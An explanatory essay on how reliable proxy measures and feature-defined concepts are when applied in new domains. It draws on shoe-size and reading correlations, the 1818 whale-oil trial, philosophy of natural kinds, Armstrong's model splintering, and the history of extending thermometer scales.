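# How reliable are proxy measures and feature-defined concepts in new domains?

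## What are proxies and feature-defined concepts, and what makes a domain new?

A proxy is an observable measure that people use in place of the target, the thing they care about, when the target is harder, slower or more expensive to observe. Doctors monitor blood pressure because strokes may take decades to occur, and schools count the words a child reads aloud in a minute because nobody can observe reading ability directly. A target like reading ability, which people can only infer from indicators, is called a construct. The indicators may be quite informative. For example, *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) cites median rates for US children that rise from 100 correct words a minute at the end of grade 2 to 146 at the end of grade 6. But the count is not the same as the ability, since a child can read fast and understand very little.

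Concepts raise a related problem. People mostly learn a concept from cases, then apply it by looking for the features those cases shared. A concept is feature-defined when the features seen in known cases determine where it applies. A primary-school teacher's concept of reading comes close to this. A child who is reading looks at print, says the words, and can answer a question about them afterwards. As long as these features occur together, nobody has to decide which of them matters.

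Validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a measure as a measure of its target. It depends on how the measure is used, so a test can be valid for one purpose but not another. Shepard (2016), reviewing a century of debate over the term, argues that validation has to address how adequate a test is for specific purposes. For example, a test that ranks nine-year-olds well may not help decide which adults can follow the label on a medicine bottle.

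A domain is a population, place, period or kind of case in which the proxy and its target have a particular relationship. Geographic distance has little to do with whether a domain is new. Two primary schools in neighbouring towns probably belong to the same domain, but their pupils may belong to a different one fifteen years later.

### Shoes and reading

Schoolchildren with bigger shoes read better because they tend to be older. *Statistical causal inference methods for observational research in PER* (Adlakha and Kuo, 2023) shows this as a fork, shoe size ← age → reading ability, in which age affects both and neither affects the other.

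Published measurements allow a rough estimate of how well shoe size predicts reading ability across a school. In *Association of height, foot length, and pubertal development in children aged 3–18*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured 3,490 children in Beijing. The boys' feet averaged 17.9 cm at age six and 23.6 cm at eleven, with a standard deviation of between 1.1 and 1.7 cm within each year of age. In *Performance Trajectories and Performance Gaps as Achievement Effect-Size Benchmarks for Educational Interventions*, Bloom, Hill and colleagues (2008) averaged yearly reading gains across seven nationally standardised US tests. The gains from grade 1 to grade 6 add up to about 2.65 standard deviations. If there are equal numbers of boys at each age, and feet and reading are linked only through age, the correlation across the school is about 0.5. This figure is only approximate, because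 it combines Chinese foot measurements with American test scores. But a head teacher who knew only the pupils' shoe sizes could sort them into reading groups a good deal better than chance.

In a fork with linear relations the correlation is a product:

$$r_{\text{shoe, reading}} = r_{\text{shoe, age}} \times r_{\text{age, reading}}$$

If either factor goes to zero, so does the whole.

Transfer means using a proxy in another domain without anyone selecting or acting on it, as when we apply the shoe-size measure to adults. Girls in the Beijing survey had reached 99% of their final foot length by 13 and boys by 14. Reading gains also shrink with age, from 1.52 standard deviations between kindergarten and grade 1 to 0.06 between grades 11 and 12 in the tests that Bloom and colleagues compiled. An adult's foot size doesn't indicate age, so the first factor is zero and the correlation that ran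 through age disappears. Adult shoe size is instead mostly a proxy for sex. By 17, the boys' feet averaged 25.9 cm and the girls' 23.5 cm.

("Gone" is a slight idealisation. *Common Genetic Variants Explain the Majority of the Correlation*, a study of the Generation Scotland sample, found a correlation of about 0.16 between height and general intelligence, and tall people tend to have long feet. A trace of the relation may survive in adults for reasons unconnected with growing up.)

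The age at which foot length stops being a useful proxy for age also differs between places. *Pediatric foot anthropometry and its correlation with growth assessment* reports that among children in Ekpoma, Nigeria, foot length correlated with age at between 0.34 and 0.72 in the groups from four to nine years old, but at only 0.04 in those aged ten to twelve. In Beijing, boys' feet still grew 2.6 cm between ages ten and twelve. Testing the proxy on eleven-year-olds in one of these cities would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about the other.

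### Why a correlation has no warrant elsewhere

A correlation summarises a joint distribution, that is, how often each combination of foot length, age and reading level occurs in some population. In the fork, everything that a foot can tell about reading passes through age:

$$P(\text{reading} \mid \text{foot}) = \sum_{\text{age}} P(\text{reading} \mid \text{age}) \, P(\text{age} \mid \text{foot})$$

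Both terms on the right are facts about a particular group of people. The first depends on how schools teach and when children start. The second depends on how fast feet grow and on how many children of each age are in the building. Change any of this and the left-hand side changes too, though nobody has made a mistake about the original data. (Statisticians call such changes distribution shift and sort them by which term has moved.)

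Real correlations do change like this. *Weakening of the cognition and height association from 1957 to 2018* (Bann, Wright and colleagues, 2023) compared British children of about the same age who were born decades apart. At ten or eleven, height and verbal reasoning correlated at 0.17 among children born in 1958 and at 0.08 among those born in 2001. The cohorts took different tests, which could explain the decline, but the correlation also fell for mathematics and vocabulary scores and at a second age. In the 1958 cohort, the correlation was strongest among the shortest children. Bann and colleagues had expected this pattern because they hypothesized that poor childhood conditions once held back both growth and test scores, and that better conditions have since weakened the correlation.

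So a researcher who reported a correlation of 0.17 in 1969 would have been right, but could not have told from that figure how long it would hold. Testing more British eleven-year-olds would have narrowed the confidence interval around the 1969 figure but would not have helped predict the 2012 one. To justify applying the correlation in a new domain, a researcher would need either to know what produces it and have reason to think the same thing is at work there, or to measure the proxy and target together there.

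### Picking by the proxy, and pushing on it

Optimisation means selecting cases by their proxy value, or acting so as to raise it. The two fail somewhat differently.

Suppose a teacher tries to select the best reader in a class of twenty-five eight-year-old boys by picking the one with the longest feet. On the Beijing figures, that boy's feet would be about two and a half centimetres longer than the class average. Very little of this difference would come from age, because the whole class was born within twelve months and feet grow only about a centimetre a year at that age. He would be about seven weeks older than the average classmate, and seven weeks of normal progress is worth roughly 0.06 of a standard deviation in reading. If foot length is as weakly linked to verbal scores as height was in the 2001 cohort, that would add another 0.16. He would then be expected to read about 0.22 standard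 deviations above the class average, whereas the actual best reader should be about two standard deviations above it.

Foot length predicted reading poorly within a single class partly because the children were nearly the same age. Picking the child with the longest feet introduces a further error, even in the whole school, where the correlation was 0.5. That child is most likely an eleven-year-old whose feet are long for his age. A linear forecast from the correlation would put his reading about 1.7 standard deviations above the school average, using the standard deviation within a single year group. But having long feet for his age doesn't change his expected reading, which is that of the average eleven-year-old, about 1.1 standard deviations above the school average.

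A proxy can predict an outcome even when changing the proxy would not change the outcome. Giving children larger shoes, for example, would not teach them to read. Adlakha and Kuo point out that regressing reading on shoe size would yield the same coefficient, the product of two correlations, in a chain as in a fork. In a chain, shoe size affects a middle variable that affects reading, so the coefficient is the effect of changing shoe size. That effect is zero in a fork, where a third variable affects both shoe size and reading. The correlation between shoe size and reading is consistent with both structures, so other evidence is needed to tell which is true.

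Their more serious example concerns university physics. A student's mid-semester calculus grade may help predict the final physics grade, since it reflects general mathematical preparation and study habits. But spending extra hours on calculus in order to raise the physics grade might not work, and might even lower it if the student takes those hours from physics.

Handing out large shoes also ruins the prediction. Shoe size was informative because it followed foot length, which followed age. Once children wear whatever the school issues, their shoe size reflects school policy instead. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2023) argues that selecting or rewarding on any imperfect proxy creates pressure of this kind, which tends to make the proxy a worse approximation of the goal. This loss of correlation is called the Goodhart effect.

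### Cases of a new kind

Adults were a new population for shoe size as a proxy for reading ability, but we still know what it means for an adult to have a shoe size and to read well or badly. Extension is the use of a measure or concept on a kind of case that was absent when people formed it, such as using shoe size to estimate the reading ability of horses. Horseshoes have numbered sizes, so the proxy still gives a value, though on a different scale, but horses have no reading ability for it to track.

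The horse is easy to dismiss, but a blind child who reads braille is more instructive because we have to consider what counts as reading before we consider how to measure it. She doesn't look at print, but she gets the meaning from a written text, and most people would readily say that she reads. Another child has learned to pronounce Latin fluently but understands none of it. He looks at print and says the words, and he could score well on a words-per-minute test. Looking at print, saying the words and understanding them used to occur together. In these cases they don't, and past usage of the word "read" doesn't obviously settle whether the second child reads Latin.

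Researchers also extend proxies to new domains in more ordinary cases. When adults read silently, their reading time rises in proportion to how unpredictable the words are. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* considers what would follow if the same held for children reading aloud, but warns that this stretches the relation to a task that also involves decoding, articulation and re-reading. Seconds per word can be recorded in both settings, but it is an open question whether they measure the same thing.

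When a proxy is used in a new domain, we therefore need to ask separately whether it still tracks its target and whether the target is still well defined. Among adults, reading ability is still well defined but shoe size no longer tracks it, which we could show by measuring their feet and testing their reading. For the child with the Latin, such data won't help until someone decides what "reading" covers. That decision depends on what the word is for, such as whether the school wants to check pronunciation or comprehension. People who confuse the two questions tend to collect more data when they need to choose a definition, or argue over definitions when a measurement would answer the question.

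### External and construct validity

External validity is the extent to which a finding that is true in the setting where it was made also holds in the setting one cares about. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, apply the idea to large machine-learning models, which cost so much to train that researchers experiment on small ones and extrapolate. This sometimes works very well. One team accurately forecast the performance of a model with 67 billion parameters from models trained with a thousandth of the computation. But several groups have reported that such forecasts hold only while the mix of training data stays the same. König and colleagues conclude that experiments on small models cannot by themselves establish whether the results carry over, and that someone has to check at the larger scale.

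Construct validity concerns whether what one measured, or did, corresponds to the thing in the question. It can fail without any change of domain, as when a school equates its own pupils' reading ability with words per minute. In machine learning, researchers who want to know how much private data a model leaks often add the data in a short extra round of training, because they cannot repeat the original training. The extra round usually goes over the data several times, where the original training would have gone over it once, so it tends to exaggerate the leak. The researchers may have studied exactly the model they cared about, but they measured the effect of a different treatment. When a measure or concept is extended to a new domain, construct validity usually comes first, because one cannot ask whether a relation generalises before settling what is being related.

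Shoe size is an easy example because everyone already knows that age links it to the target. In most cases of interest, nobody has a complete list of what links the proxy to the target, which raises harder questions. What happens to a concept when its defining features no longer occur together, and can a scale be used outside the range in which it was calibrated? How would anyone find out that a test measures different things in different groups? Regulators regularly approve drugs based on early substitutes for the outcome that matters, so when is that safe? Under which assumptions are there statistical guarantees about a relation learned elsewhere, and do those assumptions hold when classifiers trained in one setting are used in another? Why do selection and reward weaken a proxy, and how far have proxies drifted from their targets once people or machines aimed at them? What can someone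 check beforehand when the target in the new domain can't be observed for years?

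## What happens to a concept when the features that defined it come apart?

In December 1818 a New York jury had to decide whether a whale is a fish. The state had recently appointed an inspector of fish oils, James Maurice, and set a penalty for selling such oil uninspected. Maurice sued a merchant named Samuel Judd over three casks of whale oil. Maurice's lawyers opened by arguing that the statute should follow "common and popular usage" (Lateral Magazine, *When whales were fish*). Judd's side called Samuel Mitchill, a professor of natural history, who testified that "a whale is no more a fish than a man" (Historical Society of the New York Courts, *Maurice v. Judd, 1818*). The jury found for Maurice in fifteen minutes.

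Linnaeus had classified whales as mammals sixty years before the trial. Burnett's (2009) book about the trial sets it in the century between Linnaeus and Darwin, when ideas of natural order were changing. Most New Yorkers had presumably learned the word "fish" from animals like cod and herring, which have fins and a tapering body and live in water. These animals also have gills, but nobody had to decide whether gills were part of the concept, because they came with the other features. Whales have those other features but lack gills.

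The visible features had also served as a proxy for hidden ones. Someone who knew only that a herring has fins and lives in the sea could safely infer that it doesn't need to surface to breathe. A whale also has fins and lives in the sea, but it drowns if kept under water. So even if the jury's classification was a good reading of the statute, it would have misled anyone who used it to predict how a whale breathes.

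John Locke's account of kinds in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1689) makes the jury's answer defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Real Essence* explains that a substance's real essence is the underlying cause of its observable qualities, while its nominal essence is the abstract idea that people form from the similarities they notice. Locke's nominal essence of gold is a yellow body of a certain weight, malleable, fusible and "fixed" (it doesn't evaporate in the fire). He then imagined a body with all the qualities of gold except malleability. Locke thought that whether this body is gold depends only on the idea each person attaches to the name, so it is gold only to someone whose idea of gold leaves out malleability.

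By the same reasoning, a whale is a fish to a juror who defines fish only by having fins and living in water, but not to Mitchill. On Locke's account, anyone who has listed the features that count can classify any new case. But people rarely have such a list, and they have had no occasion to rank features that had always occurred together. The classification also doesn't help with prediction. Calling the unmalleable metal "gold" gives no reason to expect it to melt at the same temperature as other gold.

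### Does a word follow the hidden structure?

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that the features people have in mind do not determine what words like "water" and "gold" refer to. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet like ours except that its rivers and lakes hold a liquid whose long chemical formula is abbreviated to XYZ. The liquid tastes like water and quenches thirst, and the inhabitants call it "water". In 1750, before either planet has developed chemistry, Oscar and his double on Twin Earth share every belief about the liquid in their glasses. Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless applies to H₂O and his double's to XYZ. On this view, if Oscar had called some XYZ "water", he would have been wrong, and chemists a century later could have corrected him without changing what the word meant.

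The argument rests on how people introduce such words. When someone points at a glass and calls its contents water, Putnam thought, they mean anything that is the same liquid as this, and as most of what we have been calling water. Finding out what counts as the same liquid may take any amount of research. The familiar features serve to pick out samples, and what the samples are made of then fixes the boundary. (The definition is conditional. If the glass turns out to hold gin, the speaker takes it back.)

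Putnam also imagined a piece of metal, X, that passes every test for gold known to Archimedes but isn't gold. In some situations X will behave differently from real gold. For instance, it might separate into two metals when melted. Archimedes wouldn't have known the theory, but he could have watched the experiment, and Putnam thought he would then have concluded that X may not be gold. Anyone who works with gold would plausibly conclude the same. One practical reason to care about hidden structure is that things that share it tend to keep behaving alike in situations nobody has tried yet.

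Philosophers call this view externalism because it holds that what a word applies to depends partly on things outside the speaker's head. The view has gained many supporters. "We're all externalists now," the philosopher Sarah Sawyer told the New Statesman (2025).

On Putnam's account, a new case belongs to the kind if it shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, so the whale isn't a fish and the jury was wrong, at least about the ordinary word. But he also held that two samples are the same liquid if they agree in their important properties, and he allowed that importance depends on people's interests, so someone who uses XYZ as water may sometimes call it water. If explorers found silicon-based animals on Mars that looked just like tigers, whether to call them tigers would depend on the context. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, think he still gave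 scientific interests too much weight. Cooks group tomatoes with lettuce and biologists group them with oranges, and neither are mistaken. Grouping whales with cod might well serve an oil inspector's purposes.

Jade is hard to classify even when everyone agrees to go by structure. The word covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Jadeite is a compound of sodium and aluminium, while nephrite contains calcium, magnesium and iron. They have the same distinctive texture, and Putnam reported that the Chinese drew no distinction between them. He concluded that there are two kinds of jade, and added that there would likewise have been two kinds of water if both H₂O and XYZ had been plentiful on Earth.

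Whether XYZ counts as water therefore depends on which samples people had when they learned the word. Suppose a geologist finds a third mineral with the texture of jade. The old samples have two different structures, so a shared structure can't settle whether the new mineral is a third kind of jade or an imitation. Putnam said that superficial features become decisive when the samples have enough different structures, but he didn't say how many are enough, and two is presumably not many. Some diseases raise the same difficulty. Tuberculosis turned out to have a common cause, others have only a cluster of symptoms in common, and when Putnam wrote, doctors were still arguing about multiple sclerosis. A doctor whose patient has half the symptoms can't apply Putnam's rule until somebody has found out which sort of disease it is.

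Philosophers also dispute whether Putnam could keep his verdict on Twin Earth. He later distanced himself from Saul Kripke's claim that a kind has its underlying nature necessarily. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that this left him without grounds for denying that XYZ is water, and that Kripke's claim is untenable given how scientists classify things.

### Gaps in the concept itself

Thirty years before Putnam, Friedrich Waismann had used gold to argue for something close to the opposite. Waismann, a member of the Vienna Circle who had moved to Oxford, started with a cat. Someone looks into the next room, sees a cat, strokes it and hears it purr. Later the creature grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Is it a cat with extraordinary properties, or a new species? Waismann thought that neither the way people have used the word "cat" nor any further fact about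 the animal settles the question. He called this feature of concepts open texture. (Ogleznev (2022), in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts*, notes that his German term was *Porosität*, porosity.)

Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" and "heap" are vague because people waver over cases they meet all the time, and a rule can settle those cases. Shapiro and Roberts suggest we might agree to call a man tall if he measures at least 1.835 metres. Nobody wavered over "gold" in 1945, when chemists could identify the metal by its spectrum. But Waismann asked what they would say of a substance that looked like gold, passed every chemical test for gold, and gave off a new sort of radiation. No rule adopted beforehand can settle every case like this, because nobody knows in advance what the cases will be.

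Gold-198 is a real case close to this one. It is radioactive, but chemists still call it gold because its atoms have 79 protons, like those of any other gold. Putnam's account handles this case better than Waismann's, because a hidden structure determines whether the substance is gold. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann failed to separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Gold is a fair example, since what looked like a gap in the concept was largely a gap in what people knew about atoms.

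The word "mother" is a harder case. In an example that Shapiro and Roberts take from Simon Blackburn's dictionary of philosophy, one woman produces the ovum, another carries the foetus and a third brings up the child. We may know every fact about all three women, with no hidden structure left to discover, and still have no answer to which is the real mother. Shapiro and Roberts attribute the difficulty to the word's normal use, which presupposed that one person filled all these roles (adoption aside) and included no rule for cases where she didn't. People can then rule on who counts as the mother, let the word have two senses, or coin new terms such as "gestational mother". A court deciding on custody and a doctor asking about inherited disease will want different definitions.

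In *Why Open Texture?*, Imocrante and Zanetti (2020) examine Waismann's arguments and find that they establish only that the concepts we actually use happen to be open, not that every empirical concept must be. Even this weaker result is a problem for anyone applying an existing concept in a new domain.

Waismann exempted mathematics because he thought its definitions were complete. Shapiro (2025) disagrees in *Semantic indeterminacy, concept sharpening, and set theories*, and one of his examples is "same size". People used to rely on two principles, that a whole is larger than any of its parts and that two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off one to one. The principles never conflict for finite collections, but they do for infinite ones. The even numbers are only a part of the whole numbers, so by the first principle there are fewer of them. But pairing each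 $n$ with $2n$ matches every whole number with exactly one even number, with none left over, so by the second principle there are equally many. No counting or measurement could show which principle is correct. Set theorists chose pairing, which gave them a workable theory of infinite sizes.

### Why the known cases can't settle the new one

Nelson Goodman, in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), showed that the problem doesn't depend on loosely defined words. A thing is "grue" if someone examines it before 2030 and it is green, or if nobody examines it before 2030 and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green and also grue, so these observations support "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But if a miner digs up an emerald in 2031, the first generalisation implies that it is green and the second that it is blue.

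Goodman pointed out that whether a word's definition mentions a date depends on which words one starts with, so the date in the definition of "grue" is not enough to rule it out. A second word, "bleen", could be defined as applying to blue things examined before 2030 and to green things not examined before then. A person who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and for that person "green" would be the word whose definition mentions a date.

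The point holds for any rule $f$ that fits the cases in a known domain $E$. Choose any other rule $g$, and define

$$f^*(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \in E \\ g(x) & \text{if } x \notin E \end{cases}$$

Then $f^*$ fits every known case as well as $f$ does, but it can give any answer outside $E$. The rival rule needn't be contrived. In a primary school, "children with longer feet read better" and "children with longer feet read better until their feet stop growing" fit the same pupils equally well. Here the second rule is better, even though it is longer and includes an exception.

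Goodman's own solution relies on past use. People have successfully used "green" in many predictions and "grue" in none, so "green" is entrenched and we should go on using it. This describes scientific habit fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the habit should succeed, and it gives little guidance about new concepts.

Richard Boyd, an American philosopher of science, gave a reply that goes further, arguing from the late 1980s that many natural kinds are clusters of features that some mechanism keeps together. No single feature is required for membership. A prediction about the next case is justified if the same mechanism is at work there. Traces of chromium make an emerald green, and nothing in the crystal depends on when someone first looks at it. This gives us a reason to expect green emeralds in 2031 without appealing to the history of the word "green".

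Boyd's idea is especially useful for whales because it separates the features that will carry over from those that won't. Water resists a blunt body, so animals that live by swimming fast tend to end up streamlined and finned, whatever their ancestors were. Gills, however, are inherited. Someone who knew this could have predicted that a fast sea animal descended from land animals would be shaped like a fish but still breathe air. Ichthyosaurs, extinct marine reptiles that evolved separately from whales, fit the prediction. Boyd's idea also gives us reason to be careful with jade. Jadeite and nephrite have different mineral structures that produce the same texture, so we may learn little about nephrite by testing jadeite.

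Appealing to the mechanism helps less when nobody knows what it is, as is usually the case with a new proxy. And when several mechanisms each hold part of a cluster of features together, as with the whale, understanding them helps us predict what the animal will be like but doesn't settle whether to call it a fish. Boyd accepted this, and thought that some cases would remain indeterminate however much scientists learned.

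Mark Wilson, in *Wandering Significance* (2006), doubted that working concepts have even that much unity. In his example of hardness, as Imocrante and Zanetti summarise it, engineers use the Brinell test for metals and the Rockwell test for plastics, and people also judge hardness by scratching or tapping. Each method suits certain materials and tracks a somewhat different physical property. Wilson compared the result to an atlas, in which each map is accurate about some things over a limited area and the reader has to combine several to find the way. The Brinell test, for example, measures the dent a ball leaves. Rubber springs back, so someone who took the test as the meaning of "hard" might find a pencil eraser harder than steel.

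(The physicist Percy Bridgman had drawn a stricter conclusion, that each way of measuring defines its own concept, which bears on extending a scale such as temperature.)

Wilson's mathematical comparison explains why it isn't enough to proceed by small, sensible steps. Start with $\sqrt{1} = 1$ and extend the square root to complex numbers by moving around the circle $z = e^{i\theta}$, always choosing the value closest to the last one. This gives

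$$\sqrt{z} = e^{i\theta/2}$$

After a full turn, $\theta$ is $2\pi$ and $z$ is back at 1, but the square root has become $-1$. Each step was natural, yet the result contradicts the starting value of 1. Mathematicians make the square root single-valued again by replacing the plane with a layered surface, called a Riemann surface, on which the start and end of the turn are different points. They could see the need for this surface only after extending the function.

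Something similar may happen to an ordinary concept that people extend from one material to another. On Wilson's view, we should expect a new case to inherit the usage of the nearest patch, as long as the same practical purpose applies. But we can't use his view to predict where a patch ends, or which patch governs a case between two of them. The philosopher Christopher Pincock describes Wilson's attitude as "patient realism", meaning that we wait to see how later work improves the map.

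### When a better model splits a concept

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, has tried to describe the process formally, under the name of model splintering. He represents a model as

$$M = \{F, E, Q\}$$

where $F$ is a set of features, $E$ is the set of environments in which the model is supposed to work, and $Q$ gives the probability of some features given others. In his main example the features are the pressure, volume, temperature and amount of a gas, and $Q$ comes from the ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$. The environments are ordinary conditions, in which the law is accurate for almost any gas.

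The van der Waals equation adds corrections for the attraction between molecules and for the space they take up:

$$\left(P + \frac{an^2}{V^2}\right)(V - nb) = nRT$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ differ from gas to gas. For one mole in one litre at 300 kelvin, the ideal law gives a pressure of 24.9 bar for every gas. With standard values of the constants, the van der Waals equation gives about 24.6 bar for nitrogen and 22.4 for carbon dioxide. In the better model, "one mole of gas in a litre at 300 kelvin" therefore covers many situations that the ideal law does not distinguish.

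Armstrong calls the new model $M^*$ a refinement of the old one if it covers at least the same situations and does so at least as well, for instance by being more accurate. A map $q$ connects the two by forgetting whatever the old model left out, so that nitrogen and carbon dioxide both become just "gas". A concept $C$ from the old model then needs a counterpart $C^*$ in the new one, which must agree with it on every old case:

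$$C^*(e^*) = C(q(e^*))$$

Trouble starts when several counterparts satisfy this condition. Take "fish" again (Armstrong's own illustration uses coloured eggs and cubes). The old model records only whether an animal has a fish's shape, and the new one also records gills. Let $C_{\text{shape}}$ and $C_{\text{gills}}$ each be 1 if the animal has the feature and 0 if it doesn't. Then for any $\alpha$ between 0 and 1,

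$$C^*_\alpha = \alpha\, C_{\text{shape}} + (1 - \alpha)\, C_{\text{gills}}$$

is an acceptable counterpart. A herring scores 1 and a horse scores 0, whatever $\alpha$ may be. A whale scores $\alpha$, and the old cases contain no information about $\alpha$. A concept splinters, in Armstrong's sense, when a refinement leaves it without a unique natural counterpart. Adding features doesn't always do this. If gills and shape went together in every animal, all the counterparts would agree and nobody would need to choose.

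Splintering differs from distribution shift, though the two often occur together. A classifier trained to tell cats from dogs using only black cats and white dogs may fail on a white cat. The mix of cases has changed, but the classifier still represents pictures in the same terms. In the gas example, people learned to describe the same gases in more detail.

Without the word "natural" in the definition, Goodman's problem returns, because "fish, except for this particular herring if we meet it again next year" also agrees with every old case. Armstrong acknowledges this and asks for counterparts that are simple to state in terms of the features, with some tolerance for error, but he defines both simplicity and the tolerance loosely. The formalism therefore shows where the old cases leave a choice open, but making that choice still requires a mechanism of Boyd's kind or a purpose.

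Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman define concept extrapolation as carrying a feature or concept over from one model of the world to another. They are interested in machines whose goals people have specified using today's concepts. Armstrong proposes that such a machine should watch for splintering and, when it happens, act more cautiously or ask for guidance. Training several classifiers that agree on the known cases is one way to find the rival extrapolations. He thinks it is enough to handle each transition as it comes, without a definition of happiness or fishhood that covers every possible universe.

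Asking people works well when they have a settled view they haven't spelled out. In other cases their own concept has split into parts too. Armstrong imagines Homer instructing an ancient Greek machine to increase people's honour. Honour has covered reputation, chastity, personal integrity and revenge at different times and places, though people in honour cultures mostly felt it was one thing. If the machine had asked Homer which of these to increase, he could have answered, but he would have been making up his mind as he spoke.

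## Can a measure be extended beyond the range where it was calibrated?

Temperature was once measured on a patchwork of scales, as hardness still is, but physicists now use one scale for both liquid helium and molten steel. The philosopher Hasok Chang described how scientists extended the scale in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). At nearly every stage, they had no trustworthy thermometer to check the new one against.

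### A law that nobody can test directly

With a glass thermometer we observe the volume of a liquid and infer the temperature. Chang calls the difficulty with this the problem of nomic measurement ("nomic" means to do with laws). NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on the book, breaks it into steps. We want to measure a quantity $X$, but we can observe only another quantity, $Y$. To get from one to the other we need a law:

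$$X = f(Y)$$

To discover $f$ by experiment, we would have to compare values of $Y$ with values of $X$, but we have no values of $X$ until we know $f$.

Thermometer makers got round part of the problem with fixed points, events that they believed always happen at the same temperature. They marked 0 where the liquid stood in melting ice and 100 where it stood in boiling water, and divided the distance evenly. If $V$ is the volume of the liquid, the thermometer then reads

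$$100 \times \frac{V - V_0}{V_{100} - V_0}$$

This choice of $f$ assumes that the liquid expands by the same amount for every degree, which can't be true of every liquid. When a mercury thermometer reads 50, an alcohol thermometer reads 44 and a water thermometer reads 26. All three agree at 0 and 100 because their makers set them that way, so checking them at those fixed points would not reveal the error.

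Jean-André De Luc, a natural philosopher from Geneva, tried to find the true temperatures between melting ice and boiling water by mixing hot and cold water. His scale had 80 degrees between those two points, so equal amounts of water at 0 and 80 ought to give a mixture at 40. At that calculated temperature, a mercury thermometer read 38.6, while thermometers filled with olive oil, alcohol and water read 37.8, 33.7 and 19.2. De Luc concluded in 1772 that mercury was the best of these liquids for thermometers.

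De Luc's calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at any temperature. John Dalton and René-Just Haüy started from different theories of heat and disagreed with his results. Dalton thought such mixtures must be hotter than De Luc had calculated, and Haüy thought they must be cooler. If Dalton was right, mercury was less accurate than it seemed. If Haüy was right, mercury might have been exact, or alcohol might have been better. Measuring how much heat water absorbs at each temperature could have settled the question, but that required a thermometer people already trusted.

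In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test that relied on much less theory. He reasoned that if a type of thermometer shows true temperatures, all thermometers of that type must agree with one another. This condition, which he called comparability, assumes little more than that a thing can't have two temperatures at once. Mercury thermometers failed the test, because when an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of ordinary glass read 354 °C and one made of crystal read 360.5 °C. Two air thermometers stayed within 0.3 °C of each other up to 340 °C, even though Regnault had filled one with air about a quarter less dense than the other.

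Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* points out that Regnault had shown only that the air thermometer was more consistent than its rivals, not that it was correct. A hundred clocks built to the same faulty design would also agree with each other. If two types of thermometer had each passed his test but disagreed with each other, he couldn't have used the test to choose between them.

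### Frozen mercury

All of these experiments took place at temperatures where the instruments at least kept working. In December 1759 Joseph Adam Braun, a professor in St Petersburg, took a mercury thermometer out of that range without knowing it. He stood it in snow, poured nitric acid over the snow to make it colder, and watched the mercury fall to 470 on Delisle's scale (−352 °F), where higher numbers are colder. He thought the thermometer had broken, but it was intact and the mercury would not move. Eleven days later he broke the bulb of another thermometer. Watson reported in *An Account of a Treatise in Latin, Presented to the Royal Society* (1761) that Braun had beaten the solid mercury with a pestle and cut it with a penknife.

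Braun estimated that mercury freezes at 469 on Delisle's scale, or about −351 °F, but the true figure is close to −40 °F. In *History of the Congelation of Quicksilver* (1783), Blagden explained that mercury shrinks a great deal as it solidifies, and that Braun had read this shrinkage as extra cold. In some trials, with cracked bulbs, the mercury sank to 650, which converts to −568 °F, about a hundred degrees below absolute zero. The thermometer's evenly spaced marks no longer matched the temperature once the mercury froze, because the relation between its volume and temperature had changed.

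Braun had evidence of the problem. His alcohol thermometers had agreed reasonably well with the mercury ones in milder cold, but in the mixture that froze mercury they never went below 300, or −148 °F. He even knew that mercury contracts on freezing. (Blagden remarked that if Braun had started with an alcohol thermometer, he would have seen only a small drop and might have given up before discovering that mercury freezes at all.)

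Thomas Hutchins, who governed a trading post on Hudson Bay, measured the freezing point of mercury in the winter of 1781–82. He put a mercury thermometer inside a cylinder of mercury and cooled them together. The outer mercury froze first, so he could read its freezing point while the mercury in the thermometer was still liquid. He got −40 °F (−40 °C).

His result still assumed that mercury contracts evenly down to its freezing point. In 1837 the French physicist Claude Pouillet checked this with methods that didn't use mercury's expansion. One was a thermocouple, which measures temperature by the electric current across a heated or cooled junction of two metals. Pouillet had shown that it agreed with an air thermometer down to the temperature of a dry-ice paste. The thermocouple gave −40.5 °C for freezing mercury, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The modern value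 is −38.8 °C.

### Shrinking clay

Mercury thermometers fail at high temperatures because the mercury boils and the glass melts. Josiah Wedgwood, the English potter, needed to know how hot his kilns were, and terms like "red heat" were too vague. He had noticed that clay shrinks when fired and stays shrunk. Embleton (2023), an archivist at the Royal Society, describes the instrument Wedgwood presented there in 1782. Wedgwood moulded pieces of clay to fit the wide end of a tapering brass gauge, fired them, and slid them along the gauge until they stuck. Pieces from a hotter kiln had shrunk more, so they slid further. He set zero at red heat and assumed that the clay shrank by the same amount for every degree above it.

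The scale didn't overlap with the mercury thermometer at any point. When people asked what his degrees meant in ordinary terms, Wedgwood used a piece of silver to bridge the gap. He could compare its expansion with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. One degree Wedgwood ($W$) came out as 130 degrees Fahrenheit ($F$), with red heat at 1,077 °F:

$$F = 1077 + 130\,W$$

This formula puts the melting point of silver, 28 degrees Wedgwood, at 4,717 °F, while the modern value is about 1,763 °F. It gives 17,977 °F for cast iron, which actually melts below 2,200 °F. It gives 21,877 °F for Wedgwood's hottest furnace, more than twice as hot as the surface of the sun.

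A smaller conversion factor could lower these numbers, but no conversion formula could fix the inconsistency in the clay readings themselves. The readings collected in NYU's notes put the melting point of silver at 28 in one case and 22 in another, with copper at 27, so whether copper melted before or after silver depended on which reading one used. Other people had difficulty reproducing Wedgwood's clay pieces, so his pyrometer also did badly on comparability.

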